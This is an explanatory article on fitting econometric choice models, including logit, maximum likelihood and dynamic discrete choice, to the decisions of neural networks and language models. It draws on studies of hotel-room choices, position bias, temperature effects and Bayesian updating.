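# Fitting decision models to neural network policies: what estimated choice rules reveal

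## Policies, choices and decision rules

Fitting a decision model means recording a series of choices and finding the equation that best accounts for them. Economists and psychologists have long done this with people, and researchers now do it with neural networks, computer systems whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted during training. The analyst offers a network some options, records which one it picks, and estimates how much each feature of the options influenced the choice. The network and the equation are both commonly called "models", so here "network" means the system under study and "behavioural model" means the compact equation, with parameters a person can interpret, that an analyst fits to the network's choices.

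The method has roots in psychology and economics. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists fitted regression equations to the judgements of clinicians and other experts. Econometricians built models of choice among a few distinct options. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces that work from Daniel McFadden in 1973 to Rust's 1987 extension to decisions that unfold over time. Computer scientists, starting with Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, arrived at similar mathematics independently while trying to infer an expert's goal from demonstrations. Researchers turned to language models much later. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) surveys studies from 2024 and 2025 of how these models weigh risk, delay and walking distance.

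### A choice between two hotel rooms

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms varied in view (city or harbour), floor, price (HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night), access to the hotel club, free minibar contents, provision of a guest smartphone and cancellation terms. These attributes combine into 480 possible rooms, which the researchers paired at random to make 240 choices. The prompt described a user who relies on the assistant for all decisions, presented the two rooms as Scenario A and Scenario B, and required a single letter in reply. Here, a model "chose" room A only in the sense that it produced the letter A.

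A policy is the mapping from what a system observes to the probabilities of its actions. In the hotel case, the observation is the whole prompt and the actions are the two letters, so the policy might give A a probability of 0.8 for one prompt and 0.3 for another. Such a policy is too large to write out in full, because the 480 rooms alone make 229,920 ordered pairs and every change to the instructions creates more prompts. The instructions can also strongly affect the choice. When the researchers added that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro chose the cheaper room every time.

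A behavioural model replaces this enormous mapping with a few numbers. Reusens and colleagues used eight: a weight for each of the seven attributes, and a constant for any general tendency to choose one of the two letters. Their model is a choice model, a behavioural model that gives the probability of each option from the options' attributes. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on price expresses its value in money. The weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o imply a value of about HK$1,349 for club access and HK$116 for the harbour view, compared with HK$437 and HK$771 for guests in an earlier study. Other behavioural models describe how a system plans ahead or learns from results over many steps, and they also reduce the policy to a few numbers.

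### Three meanings of "decision rule"

Rawat and Rust use "decision rule" as another name for a policy. Studies of neural networks usually use the phrase for something smaller that an analyst has extracted from the policy. It can mean at least three things: a summary of choices already made, a regularity that holds in new situations, or the steps by which the network computes its answer. The claim that GPT-4o's rule assigns club access a value of HK$1,349 could be true in one of these senses and false in another.

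If the claim is read as a summary, it concerns only the recorded choices, and the evidence it needs is those choices and a measure of how closely the equation fits them. Reusens and colleagues report a score on which 0 means no improvement over an equation with only a constant and 1 means a perfect fit. GPT-4o scored 0.80 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.63. They set no choices aside for testing because they wanted to account for the answers they had. Summaries of this kind can matter in practice, because differences in models' choices can affect how much someone pays, whatever produced them. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 language models the same choices among real New York hotels and found that GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini averaged $393.

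A regularity must also hold in choices that were not used to fit the model. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) fitted behavioural models to choices between options with four graded attributes, such as the safety and efficacy of a drug. On new problems of the same design, the models predicted the networks' choices correctly 80.4% of the time. Kireyev tested predictions on a slightly different task, using weights estimated from choices between two hotels to predict picks from lists of five. Those predictions were correct 42 to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

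Whether a rule fitted to one kind of behavior extends to another has to be tested case by case. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the network is more likely to choose. These utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then gave the same networks writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. If the utilities worked as incentives, the networks should have written better for a highly ranked outcome than for a low-ranked one. Blind judges could detect better work, since they preferred the version written after the networks were simply urged to try hard 76.8% of the time. But they preferred the work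 done for the highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, so the rule that predicted choices between outcomes did not carry over to effort.

Econometricians similarly distinguish between reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour, and structural models, which infer preferences in order to predict the effects of a change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because the tax has varied so little, past behaviour alone offers almost no guide to the effect of a large cut. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would respond to tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

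In its most demanding sense, a "decision rule" describes the steps inside the network. If the weights in the equation describe those steps, the network should represent club access and price as separate quantities somewhere in its computation and weigh one against the other. Accurate predictions do not establish this, because a quite different computation could produce the same choices. Kireyev encountered this problem with hotel brands. Of the 23 networks whose choices responded to the options, eleven favoured all five major chains over independent hotels with the same price and measured quality, and seven still did after the analysis adjusted for neighbourhood. The remaining effect may reflect a preference or an association with brand names learned from training text, and Kireyev concludes that it is impossible to tell which from behaviour alone.

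Some researchers offer only as-if accounts, meaning that they use their estimates to predict choices without claiming that the system computes what the estimates describe. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) takes a large regression weight to mean that a network behaves as if a feature matters more. It also points out that when a network and a person choose differently, their mechanisms must differ, but when they choose alike, their mechanisms may or may not match. Behaviour can therefore rule out a proposed procedure more easily than it can confirm one.

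The neuroscientist David Marr's framework, used in psychology and neuroscience, separates the problem a system solves from the representations and algorithms it uses, and both of these from their physical realisation. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply this framework to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* and match methods to levels. Patterns of error and judgements of similarity can support inferences about an algorithm, while studying the physical realisation requires work on the artificial neurons themselves, for instance swapping internal signals between runs and observing the output. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that claiming a language model has explained a person's choice, rather than just predicted it, requires evidence that would come out differently if a rival explanation were true. This standard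 also suits fitted rules, because many rival rules can fit the same choices well.

### Likelihood

To find the best parameters, analysts need a way to score them against a record of choices. The usual score is the likelihood. Suppose a network faces ten pairs of rooms and takes the cheaper room in seven. Treat each choice as the toss of a coin that lands on "cheaper" with some fixed probability *w*. The probability of seven such results in ten tosses is

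120 × *w*⁷ × (1 − *w*)³,

where 120 counts the orders in which seven cheaper and three dearer choices can occur. Myung (2003), in *Tutorial on maximum likelihood estimation*, works through the same numbers. With a fair coin, *w* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.117. With *w* = 0.7 it gives 0.267, and with *w* = 0.9 only 0.057. No value does better than 0.7, so 0.7 is the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value under which the observed choices are most probable.

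The likelihood uses the same arithmetic as ordinary probability. A probability calculation starts with a known coin and works out how probable different results are, whereas the likelihood starts with the observed results and compares how probable different coins would make them. It shows how strongly the data support one value of *w* over another, but it does not give the probability that *w* equals 0.7. Ten choices favour 0.7 over a fair coin by a factor of only 2.3. If the network took the cheaper room in 70 pairs out of 100, the factor would be more than 3,700.

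Choice models let the probability of choosing the cheaper room vary from pair to pair. For example, a network might face four pairs, two with a large price gap and two with a small one, and take the cheaper room in both large-gap pairs and in one of the others. A single probability for all four pairs fits best at *w* = 0.75, which gives these choices a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.11. A rule that sets the probability at 0.9 for large gaps and 0.5 for small ones gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.20. Fitting a choice model works the same way with more attributes. Each setting of the weights implies a probability for every recorded choice, and the computer searches for the setting with the highest product of these probabilities (in practice, the highest sum of their logarithms). Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the choices are independent. A close fit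 is weak evidence by itself, because a rule with two adjustable numbers can always fit the record at least as well as the single-probability rule it contains as a special case.

### Random utility

Random utility theory explains how a choice can be modelled as a coin toss, even though few people would say they choose hotels that way. In this theory, each option has a utility, and the decision maker chooses the option with the highest utility. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* divides the causes of a choice into factors the researcher observes and factors the researcher does not, which together fully determine the choice. Utility therefore has a systematic part, based on recorded attributes such as price and floor, and a part the researcher does not observe. For a hotel guest, the unobserved part might include a fear of heights or a bad night in a room above a harbour.

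If room A leads room B in the systematic part, the guest still chooses B when the unseen factors favour B by more than A's lead. The probability of choosing A is therefore the probability that the unseen factors do not outweigh that lead. It is near one half when the lead is small, because the unseen factors can easily outweigh it, and approaches one as the lead grows. To calculate the probability exactly, the analyst must assume a distribution for the unseen factors, and one convenient assumption gives the logit formula that most of these studies use.

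The random part of a random utility model is harder to interpret when a neural network makes the choices. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. At temperature zero the system always takes the most probable piece, so the same prompt should produce the same answer each time. Reusens and colleagues ran their main experiments this way and still fitted a random utility model. They argue that the random part then reflects differences between one pair of hotel rooms and the next that the equation does not capture, rather than chance variation in repeated answers. Because the analyst wrote the whole prompt, the random part does not represent an unobserved personal trait, such as a guest's fear of heights. It may instead include systematic effects missing from the equation, such as a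 minibar counting for less when the room comes with club access.

### How a network differs from a human subject

A survey of hotel guests can ask each person only a limited number of questions before their attention fails. Language models can be queried far more often. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) made more than 60,000 calls to twelve models, using three kinds of traveller and nine paraphrases of the prompt. At temperature zero, repeating an identical question adds no information, so additional queries need new pairs of options or new wordings. An analyst can also start each query from a blank context so that earlier choices don't affect later ones. Human studies usually pool many people whose tastes differ, but a network with fixed weights and a fixed prompt format is a single subject, so Reusens and colleagues left out the statistical methods economists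 use to model varied tastes.

Researchers can examine a neural network in some ways that they cannot examine a person. Anyone who has the network's weights can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from its output, whereas a psychologist has to estimate a person's probabilities from many repeated choices. If the network writes out reasoning first, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, so the analyst has to average over many runs. The analyst can also record and alter the network's internal signals, or retrain it, for example on choices that follow a known rule, to test whether the fitting method recovers that rule. However, Ku and colleagues note that the companies behind many leading systems do not release the weights or the training data. Outsiders therefore have to study those systems mainly through their behaviour.

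Networks also respond to things that aren't in the room descriptions, such as the order in which the hotels are listed. Five of the 28 networks in Kireyev's study chose the first hotel listed 88 to 100% of the time, and Kireyev excluded them from the estimates of preference. Weaker position biases are common. Across the twelve networks that Baig and colleagues tested, the top position was worth about $12 a night on average, and for one network it was worth roughly ten times the typical amount. An analyst can separate the effect of position from the effect of the rooms by showing every pair in both orders.

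Wording is harder to balance out, because every prompt has to use some words. Reusens and colleagues suspected that club access looked valuable partly because the prompt described its breakfasts and evening cocktails at length. When they cut the description to a bare mention of the club, Llama 3.3 70B's estimated value for it fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Descriptions can sway people in this way too. The format of the question can also change a network's estimates, even when the description of the options stays the same. When Kireyev had Phi-4 Mini reason in writing before it answered, the implied price of one extra point on a hotel's ten-point review score dropped from $1,020 to $147, though the network favoured better reviews and lower prices in both formats.

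## Fitting a choice model to single decisions

The simplest decisions to model are single choices that do not affect what the network faces next. The analyst writes every option in such a study, and those options limit how informative the estimates can be.

### Designing the choices

In a real hotel, rooms with a harbour view tend to be on high floors and to cost more. If every view room in a set of choices were also on the higher floor, a network that chose the view room could be responding to either attribute, and more choices of the same kind would not show which. Analysts therefore vary the attributes independently. Reusens and colleagues used each of their 480 possible rooms exactly once, so view and price were uncorrelated across the whole set. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) instead generated 10,000 random pairs of fictional immigrants with nine attributes, such as profession,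 language skill and country of origin. Two OpenAI models, versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo from November 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, then chose which of each pair to admit to the United States.

If one room is both cheaper and better than another, nearly any sensible rule picks it, so the choice shows little about how a network trades price against quality. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems...*, built their comparisons around trade-offs. They prompted language models to take the perspective of patients, physicians or operations staff and to choose between ways of running an emergency department. Each option had an average waiting time and a number of weekly opening hours for a minor injuries unit, and none of the eleven options beat another on both. For every pair, the researchers calculated the break-even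 weight, which is the weight on waiting time that makes the two options equal, and they picked pairs with widely spread break-even weights. If the network weighs the two outcomes at all, its choice suggests whether its own weight on waiting time is above or below the break-even weight. The researchers also included five pairs in which one option was better on both counts, to check that the numbers affected the choice.

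### From utility to probability

Suppose a network chooses between two rooms that differ only in view and price, and that its choices follow a logit model with a coefficient of 2 for the view and −0.05 for each euro. The utility of a room is then

*V* = 2 × view − 0.05 × price,

where view is 1 for a room with the view and 0 for a room without it. The probability of choosing the view room depends on *d*, its utility minus the utility of the other room:

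*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

At equal prices *d* is 2, and the formula gives the view room an 88% chance of being chosen. If the view room costs 40 euros more, *d* falls by 0.05 × 40 = 2 to zero, and each room has a 50% chance. Forty euros is therefore the network's willingness to pay for the view, the extra price that offsets it. Dividing the view coefficient by the size of the price coefficient gives the same figure, 2 / 0.05 = 40.

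Doubling both coefficients makes the choices more consistent but leaves the 40 euros unchanged:

| Extra price of the view room | Chosen, with coefficients 2 and −0.05 | Chosen, with coefficients 4 and −0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 88% | 98% |
| 20 euros | 73% | 88% |
| 40 euros | 50% | 50% |
| 80 euros | 12% | 2% |

The size of a logit coefficient depends on both the importance of the attribute and the spread of the unobserved part of utility. If the view and the price mattered twice as much to a network's choices, and the unobserved influences were also twice as large, its choice probabilities would not change. Views therefore don't necessarily matter twice as much to a network with a view coefficient of 4 as to one with a coefficient of 2. Ratios of coefficients from the same network avoid this problem because the spread cancels.

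The formula assumes that the unobserved part of utility varies independently between options and follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right-hand tail. Reusens and colleagues describe their errors as normally distributed, which strictly calls for the probit formula instead, though the two formulas usually give very similar probabilities.

The single figure of 40 euros also depends on every euro counting equally. Kireyev considered three versions of the price term for hotel choices. In the simplest, every dollar counts equally. Another uses the logarithm of price, so an extra dollar counts half as much at $400 a night as at $200, and willingness to pay rises in proportion to the room's price. The most flexible divides the prices into ten equal-sized groups and gives each its own coefficient, which can reveal a threshold, or a range in which a higher price makes a hotel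 more attractive.

### Estimating the coefficients

An analyst starts with choices and has to find the coefficients. Suppose the record holds 100 choices at equal prices, in which the network took the view room 88 times, and 100 choices with the view room 40 euros dearer, in which it took it 50 times. Any pair of coefficients implies a probability *P*₀ of choosing the view room in the first set and *P*₄₀ in the second. The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of all 200 choices:

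*LL* = 88 ln *P*₀ + 12 ln(1 − *P*₀) + 50 ln *P*₄₀ + 50 ln(1 − *P*₄₀).

With both coefficients at zero, *LL* is −138.6. With 2 and −0.05 it rises to −106.0, its maximum apart from rounding. Coefficients of 4 and −0.10 imply the same 40 euros but reach only −119.1, because they predict 98% where the network chose the view room 88% of the time. The choices therefore determine the size of the coefficients, even though that size has no separate interpretation. The sum has the same form with more attributes. The logit log-likelihood has no false peaks, so the search can start anywhere.

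The fit score that Reusens and colleagues report is 1 minus the ratio of two such sums, the log-likelihood of the fitted model divided by that of a model with only a constant. If a network picks the two letters about equally often, a score of 0.80, like GPT-4o's, means the fitted model typically gave a probability of about 87% to the room the network chose.

The log-likelihood also shows how precise the estimates are, because when its peak is sharper, fewer other values fit the choices nearly as well. For the 200 choices above, the standard formulas give 95% intervals of 1.4 to 2.6 for the view coefficient, 0.032 to 0.068 for the size of the price coefficient and about 32 to 48 euros for willingness to pay. The last interval is proportionally narrower than the other two because errors in the two coefficients tend to move together and partly cancel when one is divided by the other. Boresta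 and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the fitted probabilities, refitted the model to each set and used the middle 95% of the resulting weights as their intervals.

Even a large experiment can produce wide intervals. Mao and Zhao estimated that GPT-4 was 15.6 percentage points more likely to admit someone escaping persecution than someone joining family, with an interval from 9.5 to 21.6 points after 10,000 choices. Such intervals are also calculated assuming the logit formula is correct, so they don't include uncertainty about whether the network follows some other rule.

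Predicting held-out choices is a partial check on that. The analyst should hold out whole pairs of options, since the same pair in reverse order is hardly a new decision. Boresta and colleagues fitted their model to 24 pairs and tested it on 31 others, alongside a rival model that used only the order of the options. For the smaller of their two networks, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the fitted model correctly predicted between 85.5% and 90.3% of the held-out choices, depending on the role, and the rival had the same accuracy in each role. Both models predicted the first option every time, so their high accuracy reflected how often the network chose that option and did not support the estimated trade-off.

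### Using the network's own probabilities

When the network's letter probabilities are available, the analyst can fit the model to them directly instead of collecting 200 answers. If the network gives the view room a probability *q*, that pair contributes

*q* ln *P* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *P*)

to the sum. Maximising the sum is the same as minimising the cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly one set of probabilities predicts another. Exact probabilities of 88% and 50% return coefficients of about 2 and −0.05 with no sampling error. With 100 sampled answers, an underlying 88% could easily appear as 85% or 91%.

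Any remaining misfit comes from the behavioural model. The model in the example predicts 73% at a price difference of 20 euros, so if the network outputs 85%, chance cannot explain the gap. The estimates still depend on which pairs the analyst chose and how the prompt described them.

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares estimates from these probabilities ("model belief") with those from sampled answers ("model choice"). The benchmark was a model fitted to 1,000 sampled answers per scenario. With the same small number of runs, model belief gave better parameter estimates than model choice, and better predictions in three held-out scenarios. Additional runs improved both.

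### Temperature and deterministic choices

Sampling temperature changes the size of the coefficients without changing the network's weights. The software divides a language model's scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so for a one-letter answer, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between A and B. A network with coefficients of 2 and −0.05 at temperature 1 therefore has coefficients of 4 and −0.10 at temperature 0.5, and of 1 and −0.025 at temperature 2. Its willingness to pay is 40 euros at all three temperatures. An analyst who compared the coefficients of two networks run at different temperatures could mistake the effect of temperature for a difference in preference.

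This rescaling fails if the network writes out its reasoning first, because temperature then changes the reasoning too. It also fails when the software discards unlikely candidates. Boresta and colleagues ran their networks at a temperature of 0.7 with a common setting that keeps the most probable candidates until their combined probability reaches 90%, and discards the rest. An option with a 95% probability is then always chosen.

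At temperature zero, the network in the example takes the view room whenever it costs less than 40 euros extra and refuses it whenever it costs more. Suppose the analyst tries price differences of 0, 20, 30, 50 and 80 euros. Coefficients of 2 and −0.05 make the network's actual choice the more probable one each time. Coefficients of 4 and −0.10 raise the probabilities of those choices, and 40 and −1 bring them close to 1. The likelihood keeps rising as the coefficients grow in magnitude without limit, a problem statisticians call perfect separation. The fitting software then either fails or stops at large, arbitrary numbers.

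The choices still contain information about the ratio. The network accepted a price difference of 30 euros and refused one of 50, so its willingness to pay is between the two, and further tests in that range would narrow the bounds. With several attributes, each choice rules out some combinations of weights, leaving a range of possible ratios. Boresta and colleagues kept their coefficients finite by adding a small penalty for large values. This makes the calculation workable, but when the choices are perfectly separable, the penalty determines how large the coefficients are.

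A network can come close to this extreme on one attribute and still trade off the others. In Mao and Zhao's experiment, GPT-4 almost always rejected applicants who had once entered the United States without authorisation. GPT-3.5 was only 34.7% less likely to select them, similar to people, who were 28.7% less likely.

### Willingness to pay in the hotel study

Reusens and colleagues ran their main experiment at temperature zero but still obtained finite coefficients, because no weighted sum of the seven attributes perfectly separated the rooms a network took from those it refused. The size of the coefficients therefore reflects how closely the choices follow a weighted sum.

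Before fitting, the researchers put the attributes on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. In this design the standard deviation is about HK$566 for price and 0.5 for a yes-or-no attribute, so multiplying a ratio of coefficients by 566 / 0.5 converts it back into money. For club access, Llama 3.3 70B had a coefficient of 1.94 against −1.17 for price, which gives a willingness to pay of about HK$1,874. Gemini-3.1-Pro had 9.94 against −13.25, which gives HK$849. Gemini's club coefficient was about five times Llama's, but its willingness to pay was less than half.

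The researchers then swapped the contents of options A and B in all 240 pairs and refitted the model. The table gives figures in Hong Kong dollars, with the original order first in each cell and the reversed order second. The last column gives the estimates from the earlier study of hotel guests.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
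| Each higher floor | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

Club access had the highest estimated value of any yes-or-no attribute for every network in both orders, and the estimated value of a refundable booking was far higher for all three networks than for the guests. The exact amounts are less reliable. GPT-4o's estimated value for the view more than tripled when the order changed, and its view coefficient was statistically distinguishable from zero only in the second fit. The researchers also repeated the experiment ten times in each order at a temperature of 0.7. The estimates clustered around those from temperature zero,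 with Gemini's varying least and Llama's most. Rewording the room descriptions produced a similar pattern, though some of Llama's values became negative.

Some prompts made willingness to pay impossible to estimate or interpret. When the prompt included the budget-minded student, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the researchers could not fit a logit model. Its choices still set an upper limit for that prompt. In pairs where the more expensive room cost HK$400 more, the smallest price difference in the design, Gemini's willingness to pay for all the extra amenities combined must have been less than HK$400.

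When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's estimated value for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, although no room in the study cost more than HK$3,200. The estimate is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, so it becomes very large when that coefficient is close to zero. The figure therefore suggests that price hardly affected Gemini's choices, not that Gemini would pay that amount. Adding three examples of the traveller choosing expensive rooms made the price coefficient positive. Dividing by it would have given every amenity a negative value, and the researchers left those figures out. They also excluded several smaller networks that had positive price coefficients, poor model fits or a strong tendency to choose the first option.

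### Adding a term for presentation order

A tendency to take the first option can distort the other estimates, so analysts give position its own coefficient. In the earlier example, the network had coefficients of 2 for the view and −0.05 for price. If being listed first also adds 1 to a room's utility, and the view room always comes first, the fitted model cannot separate the effect of the view from that of position. It estimates a view coefficient of 3 and a willingness to pay of 60 euros.

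Showing every pair in both orders removes this error from the ratio, even without an order term. At equal prices, the network takes the view room 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. The average is 84%, which yields a view coefficient of about 1.67. The price coefficient shrinks in the same proportion, so the estimate of 40 euros is correct, but the network looks noisier than it is. Adding the order term recovers the coefficients of 2 for the view, −0.05 for price and 1 for order. Kireyev did both, showing each pair in both orders and including a constant that absorbs any steady preference for the first position.

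Order effects are easier to compare in money than as raw coefficients. In the original order of the hotel study, the constant for option B was −1.98 for Llama, which implies that it would choose A 88% of the time if the rooms were identical. Gemini's constant was slightly larger in magnitude, at −2.42. Dividing each constant by the model's price coefficient converts it to money. An otherwise identical room in position B would have to be about HK$960 cheaper for Llama to choose it half the time, but only about HK$100 cheaper for Gemini.

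Boresta and colleagues' study shows how much an order term can change the conclusion. Their larger network, Qwen3.5-27B, took the first option in 82% of held-out choices in the patient and physician roles and 69% in the operations role, whereas a network with no order bias would take it half the time. The researchers compared the full model with the order-only model using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual choice, so lower is better. Adding waiting times and opening hours to the order-only model cut the score from 0.170 to 0.095 for the patient role and from 0.213 to 0.142 for the operations role. For the physician role, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

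The estimated weights alone would not have shown this. On a scale where 1 puts all the weight on waiting time and 0 puts it all on opening hours, the larger network's weight in the patient role was 0.75, with an interval from 0.71 to 1. The smaller network's weight in the same role was similar, at 0.70, but its interval covered the whole scale from 0 to 1. In the extra pairs where one option was better on both waiting time and opening hours, the smaller network chose the worse option six times out of thirty, always when the better one came second.

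A single order term assumes that position adds the same utility in every pair, but it changes the choice probabilities most when the two options are close in utility. With a term of 1, moving a room from second to first raises its probability from 27% to 73% when the rooms are otherwise equal, but only from 95% to 99% when the room's attributes already give it a lead of 4 in utility. The term does not help if a network always takes the first option, because the network's choices then contain no information about the attributes. Boresta and colleagues also caution that setting the term to zero in the equation does not establish what the network would choose if order had no effect on it.

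### Weighing prior odds against evidence

A choice model can also describe how a network combines pieces of information. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses people's choices from earlier laboratory experiments and compares them with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the task, an experimenter picks one of two bingo cages at random, with known probabilities, draws some balls from it and asks which cage they came from. The best answer follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the draw by the strength of the evidence.

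For example, suppose cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, while cage B holds three of each. The experimenter selects A with probability one third, then draws six balls, returning each one before the next draw. Four are N and two are G. This evidence favours A by 1.4 to 1, but the prior odds favour B by 2 to 1. Together they give A a probability of 41%, so the better answer is B. Someone who ignored the prior odds would give A a probability of 58% and choose it.

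The behavioural model lets the two sources of information have different weights:

perceived log-odds of A = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × ln(evidence odds) + *b*₂ × ln(prior odds).

Under Bayes' rule, *b*₀ is 0 and both weights are 1. Too much weight on the evidence relative to the prior corresponds to the representativeness heuristic, and too little corresponds to conservatism. A logit formula then converts the perceived probability into a chance of choosing A, which depends on how much more reward the subject expects from A than from B, divided by the noise. Doubling both the reward and the noise leaves this chance unchanged, so the data can determine only their ratio. For GPT, temperature contributes to this noise.

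Bayes' rule was the best single description of the human choices overall, but a significant share of people departed from it in one direction or the other. The GPT models were also biased. GPT-3.5 performed worse than people, while GPT-4o's choices were almost perfectly Bayesian.

Choices that good are consistent with a range of weights, for the same reason that deterministic hotel choices only give bounds on willingness to pay. In the six-ball example, suppose *b*₀ is 0 and the prior probability of cage A is one third, one half or two thirds, depending on the trial. A subject who always gives the Bayesian answer could then have a prior weight anywhere from about 0.51 to 1.49 times the evidence weight. In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Mu and colleagues make the related point that decisions can be nearly optimal for particular rewards even when the beliefs behind them are not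 Bayesian.

Mu and colleagues also examined errors in GPT's written reasoning, which can distinguish between causes that produce similar estimates. Suppose a network leaves out the prior in half of its answers and applies Bayes' rule correctly in the rest. In the example with four N balls, it would choose A half the time. The fitted prior weight would be about half the evidence weight, although the network never used such a weight in any answer. Random arithmetic errors that pushed the answer towards each cage about equally often would mainly raise the estimated noise and have less effect on the ratio of the weights.

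## Fitting models of planning and learning to sequences of decisions

In the hotel studies, a network's choice of room did not affect the next pair of rooms. But a chess move changes every position that follows, and the result of a gamble is evidence about what to try next. Behavioural models for sequences like these describe how the decision maker looks ahead or learns from results.

### Actions that change later options

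Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, a bus superintendent in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Suppose a network does a simplified version of this job in a simulation. Each month an engine is either fresh or worn, and the network keeps or replaces it. Running a fresh engine costs nothing, running a worn one costs 2, and replacing an engine costs 4. If the network keeps a fresh engine, there is a 50% chance that it will be worn next month. A worn engine stays worn until the network replaces it, and the engine is always fresh the month after a replacement. In the recorded decisions, the network replaces 53% of worn engines and 5% of fresh ones.

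A logit model of single choices compares only what the two actions cost this month. Since the network replaces worn engines slightly more than half the time, the model estimates that replacement is 0.12 cheaper than running a worn engine, although it actually costs 2 more. The model has no separate term for the benefit of a fresh engine next month, so its cost estimate wrongly includes that benefit. If the bus were due to be scrapped at the end of the month, a network that looked ahead would replace a worn engine only 12% of the time, but the single-choice model would still predict 53%.

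### The smoothed Bellman equation

Economists and computer scientists describe such problems as Markov decision processes. The state, *s*, is what matters about the current situation, here whether the engine is fresh or worn. The transition probabilities, *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), give the chance that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to each possible next state *s*′. The reward, *r*(*s*, *a*), is the immediate payoff, here minus the month's cost. The discount factor, *β*, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much next month counts relative to this one. With *β* = 0.9, a cost of 1 a year from now counts as about 0.28 today.

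The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. If the decision maker always took the action with the highest *Q*, the same state would always produce the same action. Real records vary, so the model adds an unobserved part to each action's reward, as random utility theory does for single choices. If this part follows a Gumbel distribution with scale *σ* and is drawn afresh each time, the expected value of being in a state is

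*V*(*s*) = *σ* ln Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) / *σ*),

where the sum runs over the available actions. Together, the two formulas make up the smoothed Bellman equation. They imply a softmax policy, which is the logit formula with *Q* in place of utility:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) / *σ*) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*) / *σ*),

where the sum runs over every available action *b*.

Because *V* appears on both sides of the equation, a computer solves it by repeated substitution. In the engine example, with *σ* = 1 and *β* = 0.9, it can start by setting both values to zero, which amounts to ignoring the future:

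| Round | Value of a fresh engine minus value of a worn one | Chance of replacing a worn engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 1.89 | 43% |
| 2 | 2.34 | 53% |
| 3 | 2.36 | 53% |

The values themselves take many more rounds to settle, at about −10.1 for a fresh engine and −12.4 for a worn one, but only the difference between them affects the choice.

The solution assumes that the recorded state contains everything that links one month to the next. That may not hold for a language model, which usually sees the transcript of all earlier months. If an early breakdown in the transcript keeps affecting the model's decisions, a state that includes only the engine's current condition is incomplete.

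### Estimating the costs from choices

An analyst usually has the choices and wants to recover the costs. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm starts with a guess at the costs, solves the smoothed Bellman equation for that guess, and calculates the log-likelihood of the recorded choices. It then adjusts the guess and repeats these steps until the log-likelihood stops rising. For example, if the guess is 1 for running a worn engine and 4 for replacing it, the solved model predicts that the network replaces 17% of worn engines. The recorded 53% is much more probable with costs of 2 and 4.

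Solving the equation again for every guess takes the most computation. Rawat and Rust note that the number of operations in the usual fast method grows with the cube of the number of states, which is trivial for two states but impractical for millions.

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the repeated solutions. Their method first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the record, without any theory of planning, and then works backwards to the rewards. It relies on a rearrangement of the softmax formula with *σ* = 1:

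*V*(*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − ln *P*(*a* | *s*).

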